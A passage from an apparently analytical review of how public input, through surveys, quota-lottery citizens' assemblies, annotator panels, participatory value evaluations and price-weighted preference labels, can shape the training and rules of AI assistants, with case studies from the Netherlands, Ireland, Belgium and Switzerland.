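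The second survey was also online but attracted an older group. Van Uffelen, ten Caat and colleagues (2026), in *How to build a campfire?*, invited everyone in one fairly privileged part of the city. They advertised on social media, spoke at information evenings and put flyers through doors in areas with few responses. Older people, homeowners and the highly educated were still overrepresented. Putting a survey online is evidently not enough to attract young people. The neighbourhood and the lack of a paid panel may both have contributed to the imbalance.

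The skew could affect more than opinion figures, because the researchers also used participants' preferred heating systems in a computer model of the neighbourhood. They assumed that other residents of the same district would choose in the same proportions, but tenants and younger residents might have chosen differently. With 635 participants in 11 districts, each district's figures rest on an average of about 58 people. In the model, letting everyone choose cost more than steering people towards shared heat networks or towards heat pumps.

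This survey used points and sliders instead of a budget, but it showed people the consequences of their choices. Those who gave the most points to low costs still tended to choose individual heating systems, even though the screen showed that these cost more. Their written reasons suggest that ideals such as freedom of choice outweighed the cost. A developer who saw only the points would have concluded that these people wanted the cheapest option.

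### How a quota lottery works

Organisers of citizens' assemblies try to prevent such imbalances by choosing the members, but they can choose only among people who agree to take part. In Winterthur, Switzerland, the organisers of a committee that awards cultural grants drew 250 residents by lot. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) reports that 42 of them agreed to join and 38 stayed.

When more people volunteer than there are places, the organisers hold a second lottery. The panel must meet quotas, for instance for gender, age and education, so they can't simply draw names at random. Some methods of finding a panel that meets every quota give certain volunteers hardly any chance of a place. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues developed a method called leximin to prevent this (*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, 2021).

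Suppose a two-person panel must have one woman and one man, and one younger and one older person. Eight people have volunteered: one younger woman, three older men, two older women and two younger men. The younger woman can sit only with an older man, which gives three possible panels. The older women can sit only with younger men, which gives four more.

The obvious approach is to pick one of the seven panels at random. Each older man is in only one panel, so he has a one in seven chance. Leximin instead gives the panels different probabilities. It first makes the smallest chance that any volunteer has as large as possible. It then raises the next smallest as far as it can without lowering the first, and continues in this way until nothing more can improve. Here, the three panels with the younger woman get a probability of 20% each, and the other four get 10% each:

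| Volunteer | Chance if all panels are equally likely | Chance under leximin |
|---|---|---|
| Younger woman | 43% | 60% |
| Each older man | 14% | 20% |
| Each older woman | 29% | 20% |
| Each younger man | 29% | 20% |

The lowest chance rises from 14% to 20%. The younger woman's chance also rises, because every panel with an older man must include her. The quotas make equal chances for all eight volunteers impossible, but leximin makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas allow.

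A real pool can have too many possible panels to list, so the software builds a useful set of them step by step. The organisers can then number these panels and draw one in public, so people can see that nobody picked the members by hand.

### What the quotas miss

Leximin selects fairly among volunteers, but it doesn't account for people who ignored the invitation letter. If those people differ from the volunteers in a way that no quota covers, the assembly will differ from the public in the same way.

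Luxembourg's climate assembly of 2022 is a clear example. It had 60 members and 40 substitutes. Paulis, Pilet and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Enough?*, compared the participants with the population:

| Characteristic | Participants | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Have only Luxembourg nationality | 53% | 53% |
| Have a master's degree | 40% | 30% |
| Finished education at upper secondary level or below | 36% | 46% |
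| Find politics very interesting | 43% | 24% |
| Are satisfied with the government | 80% | 60% |

The match on nationality is exact, but the gap in political interest is 19 percentage points, more than we would expect from chance even with only 60 people. The deliberation probably didn't cause the gap, because the figure comes from a survey at the start of the assembly. On the assembly's own subject, 77% of participants put protecting the environment ahead of jobs and economic opportunities, whereas 51% of the public put the economy first.

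People who enjoy politics may well make good members, since they are willing to read the briefing and argue. The difference in climate views is more serious. If most members agree when they arrive, they are less likely to hear the strongest case against their recommendations, and the organisers can't claim that the public would have reached the same conclusion.

Paulis and colleagues also tested whether outsiders care about this. They told about 1,900 people one true fact about who was in the assembly and told 326 others nothing, then asked everyone how likely they were to accept its recommendations. Overall, the information made little difference. But people who had been neutral or opposed to such assemblies became more willing to accept the results when they learned that a group was fairly represented, and supporters became less willing when they learned that one wasn't.

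An AI developer that convenes an assembly could add a quota for views on AI. It might ask volunteers how often they use AI and whether they would trust an assistant with medical questions, then choose members so that their answers match the results of a national survey. Otherwise the assembly may consist largely of enthusiasts and worried critics, since people with no strong feelings about AI have little reason to give up several weekends for it.

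### Who labels AI answers

The best-known early models learned from small groups of people. InstructGPT's labels came from about 40 contractors. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reports that the people who labelled answers for Anthropic's 2022 assistant lived in the United States and that 68% of them were White. That share was fairly close to the US population's at the time, but the group's make-up was very different from that of the people around the world who now use such assistants.

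For later models, outsiders know even less. Chalkidis reviewed the public documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The documents mostly explain what annotators had to do, such as comparing two answers, and contain little about how the companies selected and trained annotators or how annotators' backgrounds might have affected their labels. Recent documents often don't disclose how the companies collected human feedback at all.

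The public dataset PRISM shows that researchers can record this information. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. Each person's ratings are linked to their survey answers about their background and views, so other researchers can check whether, say, older and younger people prefer different answers. PRISM includes samples meant to match the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States, but it is far from representative of the world, because the participants came from an online platform for paid research and the conversations were in English.

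Such records are unusual. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology, published between 2018 and 2025. A language model extracted the details, after a check showed that it agreed with a carefully reviewed set of answers about as well as human readers agreed with each other. Papers often stated how annotators were recruited, what expertise they had and how much they had labelled, but often left out their demographics, language skills, training and pay. Reporting has improved over the years, but the gaps were especially common in studies where people judged a model's output, the kind of task closest to pairwise labelling.

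Two smaller reviews found much the same. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (2025) covers 29 papers that used human annotators to build well-known tests for AI models. Seventeen reported nothing about the annotators' demographics, and none gave their age, gender or ethnicity. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Only 29 gave the number of people who had rated answers, usually fewer than 100. The count of 29 is rough because the reviewers agreed on that item little more often than by chance. Of the 94 papers, 91% did not mention any particular group whose values the AI should follow.

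This missing information is hard to recover later. The Amsterdam researchers could correct for where people lived only because they had asked them. A developer that didn't record its annotators' ages can't find out whether older people's labels need more weight, and can't reweight them if they do.

The usual demographic questions would not be enough for every subject. For the question about the drowsy friend, the developer would also need to ask annotators whether they had ever cared for someone ill, and whether anyone had ever passed on private information about their own health.

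## Studies that train or fit AI systems on each kind of input

Who labels AI answers may affect how the trained model behaves, and so may the form of the input, such as prices or written reasons. Researchers can test both effects by training copies of a model on different input and comparing how the copies behave.

### Rules written by a thousand Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to write rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on them. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, believe this was the first language model fine-tuned on rules collected this way. Anthropic already trained its Claude models on a "constitution", a written list of principles, and the experiment replaced that list with the public's rules.

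The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company and matched the sample to the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the company didn't track. They also left out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023, only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

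According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own.

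The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They also removed some rules that the training method couldn't implement, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity.

An algorithm then divided the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying its support in the two groups:

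score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller group agree with a statement, it scores 0.57, although about 83% of all participants support it. A statement with 80% support in both groups scores 0.64 and ranks higher. This scoring makes it harder for the larger group to outvote the smaller one.

The cut-off was 0.723, roughly the score of a statement with 85% support in both groups. The researchers chose it to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. They merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) reported that the public's list had 75 principles and the company's had 58. About half the ideas appeared in both. The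 public's list put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

Anthropic trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same. It used a method called Constitutional AI, in which an AI model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. Developers then train on these choices as they would on a human annotator's. The model trained on the public's rules therefore learned them from pairwise labels made by an AI system.

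| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language understanding | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, in Elo points | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harm, in Elo points | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

Elo points convert win rates into scores. A lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons, so people who chatted with both models found little difference between them. The paper also leaves unclear which model they found safer, because it calls the last measure "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another.

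The models differed most clearly on a test of social stereotypes, where the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories. The reduction was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

The public's model matched Americans' answers to opinion polls less closely than the other model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for both liberals and conservatives. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. Declining fits the public's rules, since people who hold opinions can still want a neutral assistant. But the public's model was more willing to answer controversial questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the evidence shows the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

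These tests suggest that public rules can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable, but they don't directly measure whether either model followed its constitution.

The vote gave much less information about trade-offs. For the typical statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing differed by about 75 percentage points. Huang and colleagues take this gap as a sign of common ground, and some of it probably is. But participants could agree both that an assistant should be helpful and that it should protect privacy without saying which should give way when the two conflict, as they do when someone asks about a drowsy friend's medicines. The researchers gave every principle the same weight and, as they acknowledge, left the trade-offs to the model.

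### What developers have done since

In 2025, OpenAI had about 1,000 people rank answers to help improve its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It also had a reasoning model rank the same answers by applying the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

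Researchers and AI models then turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI didn't check with the participants whether the proposals matched what they meant, which is a weakness because a ranking of four answers can support several different rules.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it presents as a description of its own intentions for Claude's values. The document acknowledges external reviewers and lists several Claude models among its authors.

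Anthropic has also begun to survey the public on a much larger scale. In June 2026, it published results from nearly 52,000 Americans, 64% of whom feared that AI would cause job losses (Anthropic, 2026). The survey should measure public opinion much more precisely than the 2023 exercise could. But a fear of job losses doesn't translate into a rule for answering a question about doses, which is the kind of rule the 2023 participants were writing.

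### The same kind of label from a different group

Researchers have since used the 2023 constitution to evaluate other models. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used it to test whether choosing annotators by lottery improves a model. Their data came from PRISM, a public dataset that links people's ratings of AI answers to their backgrounds.

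The researchers turned the ratings into pairwise labels. When a person scored two answers to the same message differently, the higher-scoring answer won, regardless of the size of the gap. The experiment asked different people in the same way, and every model learned from labels in the same format, so the format can't explain any difference between the models. The experiment doesn't test deliberation, because the panel's members never met.

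The researchers chose the panel using leximin, the method that some citizens' assemblies use. They set quotas for seven characteristics of US adults: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 people. It resembled the country in these characteristics, but only 56 of its members had taken part in PRISM from the United States.

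Sana and colleagues trained versions of Meta's Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions about each of the 75 public principles and ranked the models' answers from best to worst, five times for each question. The table gives the results for the largest models, where an answer gets 4 points for coming first and 0 for coming last:

| Training data | People | Pairwise labels | Average points |
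|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own sample of the US population | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Everyone, weighted by their chance of a place on the panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | None | None | 1.49 |

The panel's model came first under all six ways of combining the rankings, but these were not six independent tests, since all used the same rankings from the same AI judge. In direct comparisons, the panel's model beat the model trained on everyone 62% of the time. The smaller models finished in the same order.

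It isn't clear that the quotas made the difference, though. The weighted model's training counted a person with a 20% chance of a place on the panel twice as much as a person with a 10% chance. Sana and colleagues prove that this gives the same training objective as averaging over all the panels the lottery could have drawn. If demographic balance were the main reason for the panel's success, the weighted model should have done nearly as well as the panel's model. But it beat the unweighted model only 52% of the time and finished far behind the panel's model.

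The panel's model may also have done better because its training repeated each label more often. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the panel's model went through its labels about 20 times, while the model trained on everyone's labels went through them twice. To check this, the researchers cut the panel model's training by more than a third. It still came first, but it had still gone through its labels about 12 times.

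The panel's members also had equal influence, whereas in the unweighted training people who had rated more answers counted for more. The researchers drew only one panel, so its result may have been due to chance. They could check by training models on several panels of 145 people chosen without quotas. If those models did just as well, the demographic match would not explain the result.

A later version of the paper, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second dataset and describes the benefit as "dataset-dependent". The lottery panel still did best on PRISM. Weighting everyone's labels was more competitive when choosing a panel meant discarding much higher-quality data. So a developer with a small pool of good annotators might do better to weight their labels than to discard most of them.

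### Asking what a better answer is worth

A developer could also keep the same annotators and ask them for more information. For the CardinalPrefs dataset, Whitfill and Slocum hired five people, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with experience of labelling AI answers. The labellers picked the better of two answers and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. They made more than 25,000 of these judgements. By their own estimate, adding a price took only 6% to 10% longer than just picking an answer.

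The labellers didn't have a binding budget. The phrase "a total fixed budget across all prompts" appears in a diagram in the paper, but the instructions were to give a separate amount for each pair, and no one spent real money. A labeller could therefore offer $5 for every improvement without having to give up one to get another. Her prices show how strongly she says she feels, but she didn't have to make trade-offs when setting them. Whitfill and Slocum leave fixed budgets to future work.

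People may also name different amounts because they think about money differently. The researchers adjusted for this by dividing each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of that labeller's amounts, a measure of how much they vary. This keeps people who name large sums from dominating the data. It also removes any real difference in how much labellers care overall, as giving everyone 100 credits does in quadratic voting.

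The prices may be unreliable. On a small set of pairs that several labellers judged, agreement was only about 67%. The researchers also paid bonuses for agreement, which gave labellers a reason to guess what the others would say. The paper's example of a strong preference is an easy case, because the worse answer consisted only of "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. A slightly safer answer about a dose is harder to price.

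### How prices change the training

Whitfill and Slocum adapted direct preference optimisation to use these prices. Let g be the model's gap between the two answers. It measures how much more training has raised the probability of the preferred answer than that of the other one. Training adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss. For ordinary labels, the loss on each pair is

−log(1 / (1 + e^(−g)))

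With a price w, it becomes

(g − w)²

At the start of training, when the gap g is 0, the ordinary loss pushes equally hard on every pair, while the price-based loss pushes 50 times as hard on an improvement worth $5 as on one worth 10 cents. The price-based loss stops pushing once the gap equals the price, but the ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

The researchers first checked whether the prices contained anything a model could learn. They trained one model on the prices and another on ordinary labels, then used both to predict prices neither had seen. The model trained on prices had 56% lower squared error, which is good evidence that the prices weren't just noise. This doesn't show that the model was more useful, and the test favoured it because the other model had never seen a price.

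In a second test, labellers chose between pairs of very simple "models" that differed on only three prompts. Training on prices favoured the model the labeller chose in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on ordinary labels. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The test provides the paper's most direct evidence because people judged whole models, though tiny ones. But Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, so the size of the advantage is less certain.

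They then trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on labels simulated by a reward model. Training on exact differences in reward raised the average reward by 50% more than ordinary training on wins and losses did. It reached a higher reward after 2,000 steps than ordinary training did after 14,000. Real labellers can't give such exact values, so these results are closer to an upper limit on the benefit.

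The most realistic experiment trained the same model on the human prices:

| Measure | Ordinary labels | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the answer the labeller preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, with each pair weighted by its price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, with each pair weighted by importance, as judged by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs where one answer is better in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
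| Pairs where one answer is better in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, prices hardly changed how often the model favoured the better answer, but they made it right more often about substance and less often about style. A developer worried about medical errors would probably welcome that change.

The effects are small, however, and both models favoured the better answer about as often as expected by chance. The percentages for style match six out of nine and five out of nine, so they may come from very few pairs. The results also depended heavily on β, which controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. On the price-weighted measure, prices beat ordinary labels by 76% to 47% at the lowest β and by 28% to 23% at the highest. Prices were ahead at all three settings tried, but the results varied so much that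 it is hard to say how much prices would help a developer with a different model.

Prices probably carry useful information and seem cheap to collect. The experiments don't show whether people would give better prices with a fixed budget, where a high bid for one answer leaves less for the others. A developer could test this by giving half the labellers $20 to spend across 20 pairs and letting the other half name any amount.

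### Choices and the reasons for them

A budgeted vote shows how much someone wants an answer, but not why. Participatory value evaluations (PVEs) also ask participants for written reasons. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) used these reasons to estimate how each participant ranks five values.

The data came from a 2020 PVE on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points, rather than a sum of money, among six options, and 876 of them gave a reason for at least one choice. Human annotators had already marked the values that each reason mentioned.

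The researchers linked an option to a value if at least 20 reasons for that option mentioned it. Suppose a participant gives 60 points to large energy sites in a few places, "to protect the landscape". She gives the other 40 to letting the municipality take the lead, because "someone has to take charge". The first option has links to two values, nature and cost-effectiveness, and the second has links to all five. The simplest method adds up the points for every option linked to a value:

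| Value | Score from her points | Score after using her reasons | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature and landscape | 100 | 60 | 1 |
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 60 | 2 |
| Leadership | 40 | 40 | 3 |
| Cooperation | 40 | 40 | Joint 4 |
| Self-determination | 40 | 40 | Joint 4 |

By her points alone, nature and cost-effectiveness rank far above leadership. But leadership was her only reason for choosing the municipality, so the combined method removes that option's links to the two higher-ranked values. It then breaks ties in favour of the values she mentioned, so nature ranks above cost-effectiveness, which she never mentioned.

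To test the methods, two evaluators read participants' points and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. When the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as points alone did.

Much of this improvement probably reflects how poorly the points-only method worked. All six options were linked to cost-effectiveness, so that value received the full 100 points and ranked first or joint first whatever people chose. The reasons let the researchers distinguish between people who chose the same option for different purposes. Using the reasons alone worked nearly as well as combining them with the points.

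The test also favoured methods that use reasons, because the evaluators had read those reasons. The evaluators agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons that both judged, but these may have been unusually hard cases because the researchers had deliberately picked values that their methods ranked differently. Liscio and colleagues say it would be best to ask the participants to confirm or correct the ranking.

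Reading thousands of reasons is slow, so the researchers also trained RobBERT, a Dutch language model, to recognise the five values in the text. It scored 0.64 on a measure where 1 is perfect. To improve it faster, they first corrected its labels for the people whose points and reasons seemed to conflict most, but this worked about as well as picking people at random.

An AI developer could use the same approach with ordinary labels. Two annotators might both prefer that an assistant decline to discuss the drowsy friend, one to protect the friend's privacy and the other because a wrong dose could kill. If the user then leaves out the friend's name, the first annotator may no longer object, but the second still will. A developer would need their reasons to predict this difference, because their original labels are identical.

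### Several agreements instead of one

Averaging people's rankings of values may produce a ranking that describes nobody well. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) instead looked for several groups that could each agree on a set of values. They used the estimates for the same 876 people in Súdwest-Fryslân, taken from an earlier version of Liscio and colleagues' work.

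The algorithm represents each person as a point in a network and links people whose values are similar enough. At each step, a person's position moves towards her neighbours' positions, while a second force pulls it back towards her original values. The algorithm cuts a link when two positions are too far apart and adds one when they come close enough. Eventually, each connected group settles on a shared set of values.

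The number of groups depends on how much difference people will tolerate. The strictest of four settings produced 45 groups, many with only one person. The next two produced eight and three groups, and the loosest put everyone in one group. With eight groups, becoming a national energy supplier was the favourite option of one group and the least favourite of another, a conflict that a single average would hide.

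Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues found that people's own values were closer to their group's agreement than to a single agreement for everyone. We would expect this from almost any sensible way of grouping people. Deciding how many groups to have is harder. The survey didn't ask participants how far they were willing to compromise, so the researchers set this tolerance from the distances between people's estimated values. Errors in those estimates could also put people in the wrong group.

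An AI developer could base a few alternative settings for an assistant on groups like these, such as one that is stricter about privacy and one that is readier to discuss medicines. Users could then choose between them. This would not work for every disagreement, because when a user asks about a friend's medicines, the friend has no say in which setting the user picks.

### From a PVE to a trained assistant

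Liscio and colleagues trained a model to recognise people's values, and Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues grouped people by their values. Neither study trained an assistant to act on the results. A developer could do this by using the weights from a participatory value evaluation (PVE) as a reward.

Suppose a PVE finds that people would accept 50 needless refusals to prevent one dangerous answer. The developer could score each needless refusal as −1 and each dangerous answer as −50. An assistant trained on these scores should refuse when its answer would have more than about a 2% chance of being dangerous. The public's constitution contains principles about both helpfulness and harm but no exchange rate between them.

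The developer would have to score the danger of refusing as well as the danger of each answer. If the drowsy friend has taken an overdose, an assistant that won't discuss her medicines could delay treatment, so a score of −1 for that refusal would be far too mild.

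## Case studies of citizens' assemblies and public input on AI

Nobody appears to have put the same question about AI to both a citizens' assembly and a PVE. The closest comparison is on climate policy. *Experts and expertise in practices of citizen engagement in climate policy* (van Vuuren, van Beek and colleagues, 2024) examines how experts influenced the Irish Citizens' Assembly and a Dutch PVE with 10,810 participants.

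### Live experts and prepared options

The Irish government asked the assembly how the state could make Ireland a leader in tackling climate change. The 99 randomly selected members spent two weekends on this question in 2017 and heard from 15 speakers. Nine came from research institutes and government agencies, and the other six were advocates of low-carbon projects, including a firefighter who had started a carbon-neutral fire station. Together, the speakers proposed about 60 policies.

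Members could add their own ideas, but all 13 of their recommendations reflected policies that the speakers had proposed. One member recalled asking the experts to "tell us what to advise". The setting probably encouraged this, since the speakers stood on a podium and the chair stressed their senior positions when introducing them. Policies that one speaker pushed hard, or that several speakers mentioned, were likely to become recommendations. Experts also helped write the ballot, and one of these advisers said they had raised most of the recommendations on it.

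Before anyone took part in the Dutch PVE, researchers and policymakers selected ten options, such as a meat tax and more offshore wind. Participants used sliders to set how much extra effort the government should put into each, and the screen showed whether their choices would cut emissions by 55% by 2030. The researchers analysed 2,000 comments, and the most common complaint, with 148 mentions, was the limited set of options. Participants could suggest other policies afterwards, and some suggestions were radical, such as giving nature legal rights. The researchers printed a sample of these but left them out of the main conclusions.

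The PVE also presented experts' estimates as settled facts and gave participants nobody to question about them, whereas members of the Irish assembly could ask a speaker about a claim they doubted.

However, policymakers did learn about participants' values from the PVE. The researchers condensed participants' written reasons into four principles that policymakers had not been fully aware of. One was that people would accept measures affecting them personally only if large polluters visibly faced measures too. So a short list of options can still produce useful information about values, as long as people can explain their choices.

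Two of the researchers had helped to design the PVE. The two cases also differed in country, question and format, so the study can't isolate the effect of any one feature. Experts don't dominate every assembly. In the United Kingdom's climate assembly, experts sat with members in small groups, but the members discussed the experts' information only a little.

An assembly on the drowsy friend case could easily repeat the Irish pattern. If the pharmacist suggests a helpline and the privacy lawyer suggests deleting names, members may choose between the two and never think of a special rule for emergencies. The organiser could ask members to write down their own ideas before the first expert speaks.

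### A small group before and after a mass survey

A developer can combine the two methods. Itten and Mouter (2022), in *When Digital Mass Participation Meets Citizen Deliberation*, describe how the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân did this for its energy policy. A small group of residents first helped define six options. The municipality then put these options to all residents through the PVE whose points and reasons Liscio and colleagues later analysed. Finally, a second small group interpreted the results and wrote recommendations.

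This design deals with two of the problems in the climate PVE, because residents helped write the options and draw the conclusions. It also helps assembly members who, after months of work, start to believe that the public won't understand their proposals, as they can use a mass survey to check.

Itten and Mouter also argue that politicians will have more reason to act on recommendations if a larger group has had a say in them. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from one municipality, where they asked policymakers, councillors and members what would have gone less well with only one of the two methods. The answers can help organisers plan, but we would need to compare this municipality with similar ones that used only one method to know whether the combination led to better decisions.

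Although residents had defined the survey's options, one participant found dividing points unintuitive, and another thought the questions were too complicated for people who knew little about energy. When asked how much citizens' advice should count, 53% of participants said as much as experts' advice, and only 5% said it should be decisive.

For the drowsy friend, a group of 40 people could spend two weekends writing possible rules. Several thousand users could then choose a set of rules that stays under a cap on needless refusals, and give their reasons. A second group would turn the results into a recommendation. It should probably include some new people, since people may be reluctant to drop a rule they wrote when users don't support it.

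### What the public forums on AI asked

Most public forums on AI have asked much broader questions than this. Three examples differ a good deal in what they asked of people:

| | Risk survey with OpenAI | Belgian citizens' panel | Swiss citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2023 | February to April 2024 | November 2025 |
| People | 1,000 Americans, matched to the population | 60 Belgians, chosen by lottery with quotas | 40 citizens, alongside a survey of 734 residents |
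| Format | Online survey open for two weeks, then a discussion with six participants | Three weekends in person | Citizens' assembly |
| Subject | What would make AI safe for the public | How AI should develop in Europe | What role AI should play in society |
| Output | A ranking of 136 statements, from which the organisers drew six recommendations | Nine key messages | 20 proposals |

### Sixty Belgians and a broad question

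Belgium held its panel during its six-month presidency of the Council of the EU. According to the presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the organisers sent 16,200 letters and received 1,170 positive replies. This 7% response rate is above the usual range of 2% to 5% given by Itten and Mouter. Half of the letters went to people in less favourable social and economic circumstances, who are less likely to accept. Members received €320, childcare and, if they lived far away, a hotel room, and only three dropped out.

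The organisers asked members for a vision of how AI should develop rather than detailed recommendations, because they thought technical advice would soon be out of date. Members began by trying 15 applications of AI and talking about their own reactions, because the organisers feared that an opening lecture on AI would frame the subject for them.

The framing remained even without the lecture. Petit and Oleart observed the panel and reported in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026) that its early discussions lacked a shared understanding of AI. This gave more influence to the demonstrations, and perhaps also to the suggested reading and viewing, which included a book by Microsoft's president and the television series *Black Mirror*. More than 40 experts took part, but trade unions and digital rights groups were absent.

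More seriously, Petit and Oleart report that when members turned out to be quite critical of AI, the organisers changed the selection of experts for the last weekend to "re-balance" this view. In the panel's before-and-after survey, members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The organisers treat this as a sign that citizens' panels transform people's attitudes, but the change in experts and the lack of a control group make the results hard to interpret. The panel's message on work still warned of rising unemployment, which fits poorly with a score of 1.5.

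Petit and Oleart go further and argue that the panel was "citizenwashing", meaning that it made existing policies that served large technology companies look democratic. Their observations are good evidence that the organisers influenced the discussion, but are less convincing about the result. The members wrote that a few companies hold too much power over AI, and suggested a tax on robots to help pay for training. In its press release, *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, the Presidency acknowledged that some distance remained between citizens' concerns and the EU's AI Act. Such a gap would have been unlikely if the panel had only repeated official policy.

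Members approved every message almost unanimously. However, they were voting on whether each message should go into the report, so a member could vote yes without agreeing with the message. The objections are more informative than the vote. One member opposed making polluters pay for AI's environmental costs because it is hard to say whether the polluter is the user or the developer. Another abstained on a message he agreed with because he felt he had hardly been able to take part in the debate.

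Nobody seems to have traced a specific law or policy to the panel. It came too late to influence the AI Act, which the EU institutions had agreed in December 2023. Members presented their work to government, EU and business representatives in May 2024. In *How Belgium is Giving Citizens a Say on AI* (Wetherall-Grujić, 2024), one organiser said it would be "an amazing success" if the findings shaped the EU's strategic agenda on AI or if a later presidency held its own assembly.

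### Ranking concerns two at a time

Public consultations can also use pairwise choices, as the survey with OpenAI did to find out which risks AI companies should test for. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), participants completed a sentence about what they wanted to ensure so that AI would be safe for the public. The website showed them two possible endings at a time, and they picked the one they preferred. They could also submit their own. The software ranked the endings by their wins and losses, much as developers score AI answers from pairwise labels.

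The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements and participants wrote the other 44, including the five ranked highest. This is a good reason to let people add options, even in a survey that takes only a few minutes.

The ranking had some of the usual weaknesses of pairwise labels. The top statement combined two concerns, that people should understand AI and that they might rely on it too much, so we can't tell from its wins which concern mattered more to participants. A call for sufficient regulation came second, and letting AI "run wild" came last. But participants didn't see what regulation might cost or delay, so we can't tell how much of it they wanted.

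Moderators also removed statements they couldn't act on, including one that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. That is understandable in a survey about what to test, but the ranking therefore can't show how many people would rather stop developing AI. The Belgian panel had a similar limit, because its questions assumed that AI would be developed.

Six participants later joined a discussion with OpenAI. The organisers chose them from the first volunteers who were interested and available, so the discussion provides little evidence of how common their views were. One woman compared chatbots to satellite navigation, which has made people stop memorising routes, and worried that people could lose the ability to think critically. The organisers used comments like hers to define overreliance as less involvement in decisions, uncritical acceptance of AI answers and neglect of other sources.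 Researchers can design a test for each of these, which they couldn't do from the ranking alone.

OpenAI considered the findings and responded to them, as it had promised. It agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation, but mostly pointed to work it was already doing. Democracy Technologies noted that the response did not outline any specific steps.

### Newer assemblies and proposals

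The Swiss assembly combined a small group with a larger survey, as Súdwest-Fryslân had done, but a university centre organised it rather than a government. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) contains the survey's results and the members' 20 proposals. According to the centre's summary, *AI, good servant, bad master*, people in French-speaking Switzerland use AI a great deal despite serious concerns about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy. The proposals include regulation and support for using AI. The centre describes its mission as producing independent knowledge and encouraging informed public debate, which is a more modest aim than changing a law or a model.

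Others want assemblies to have far more influence. Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* is a campaign to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. In July 2026, it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has proposed a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) argues that such an assembly could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. These are proposals, so they provide no evidence yet about how well such assemblies would work.

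### From a recommendation to a model's behaviour

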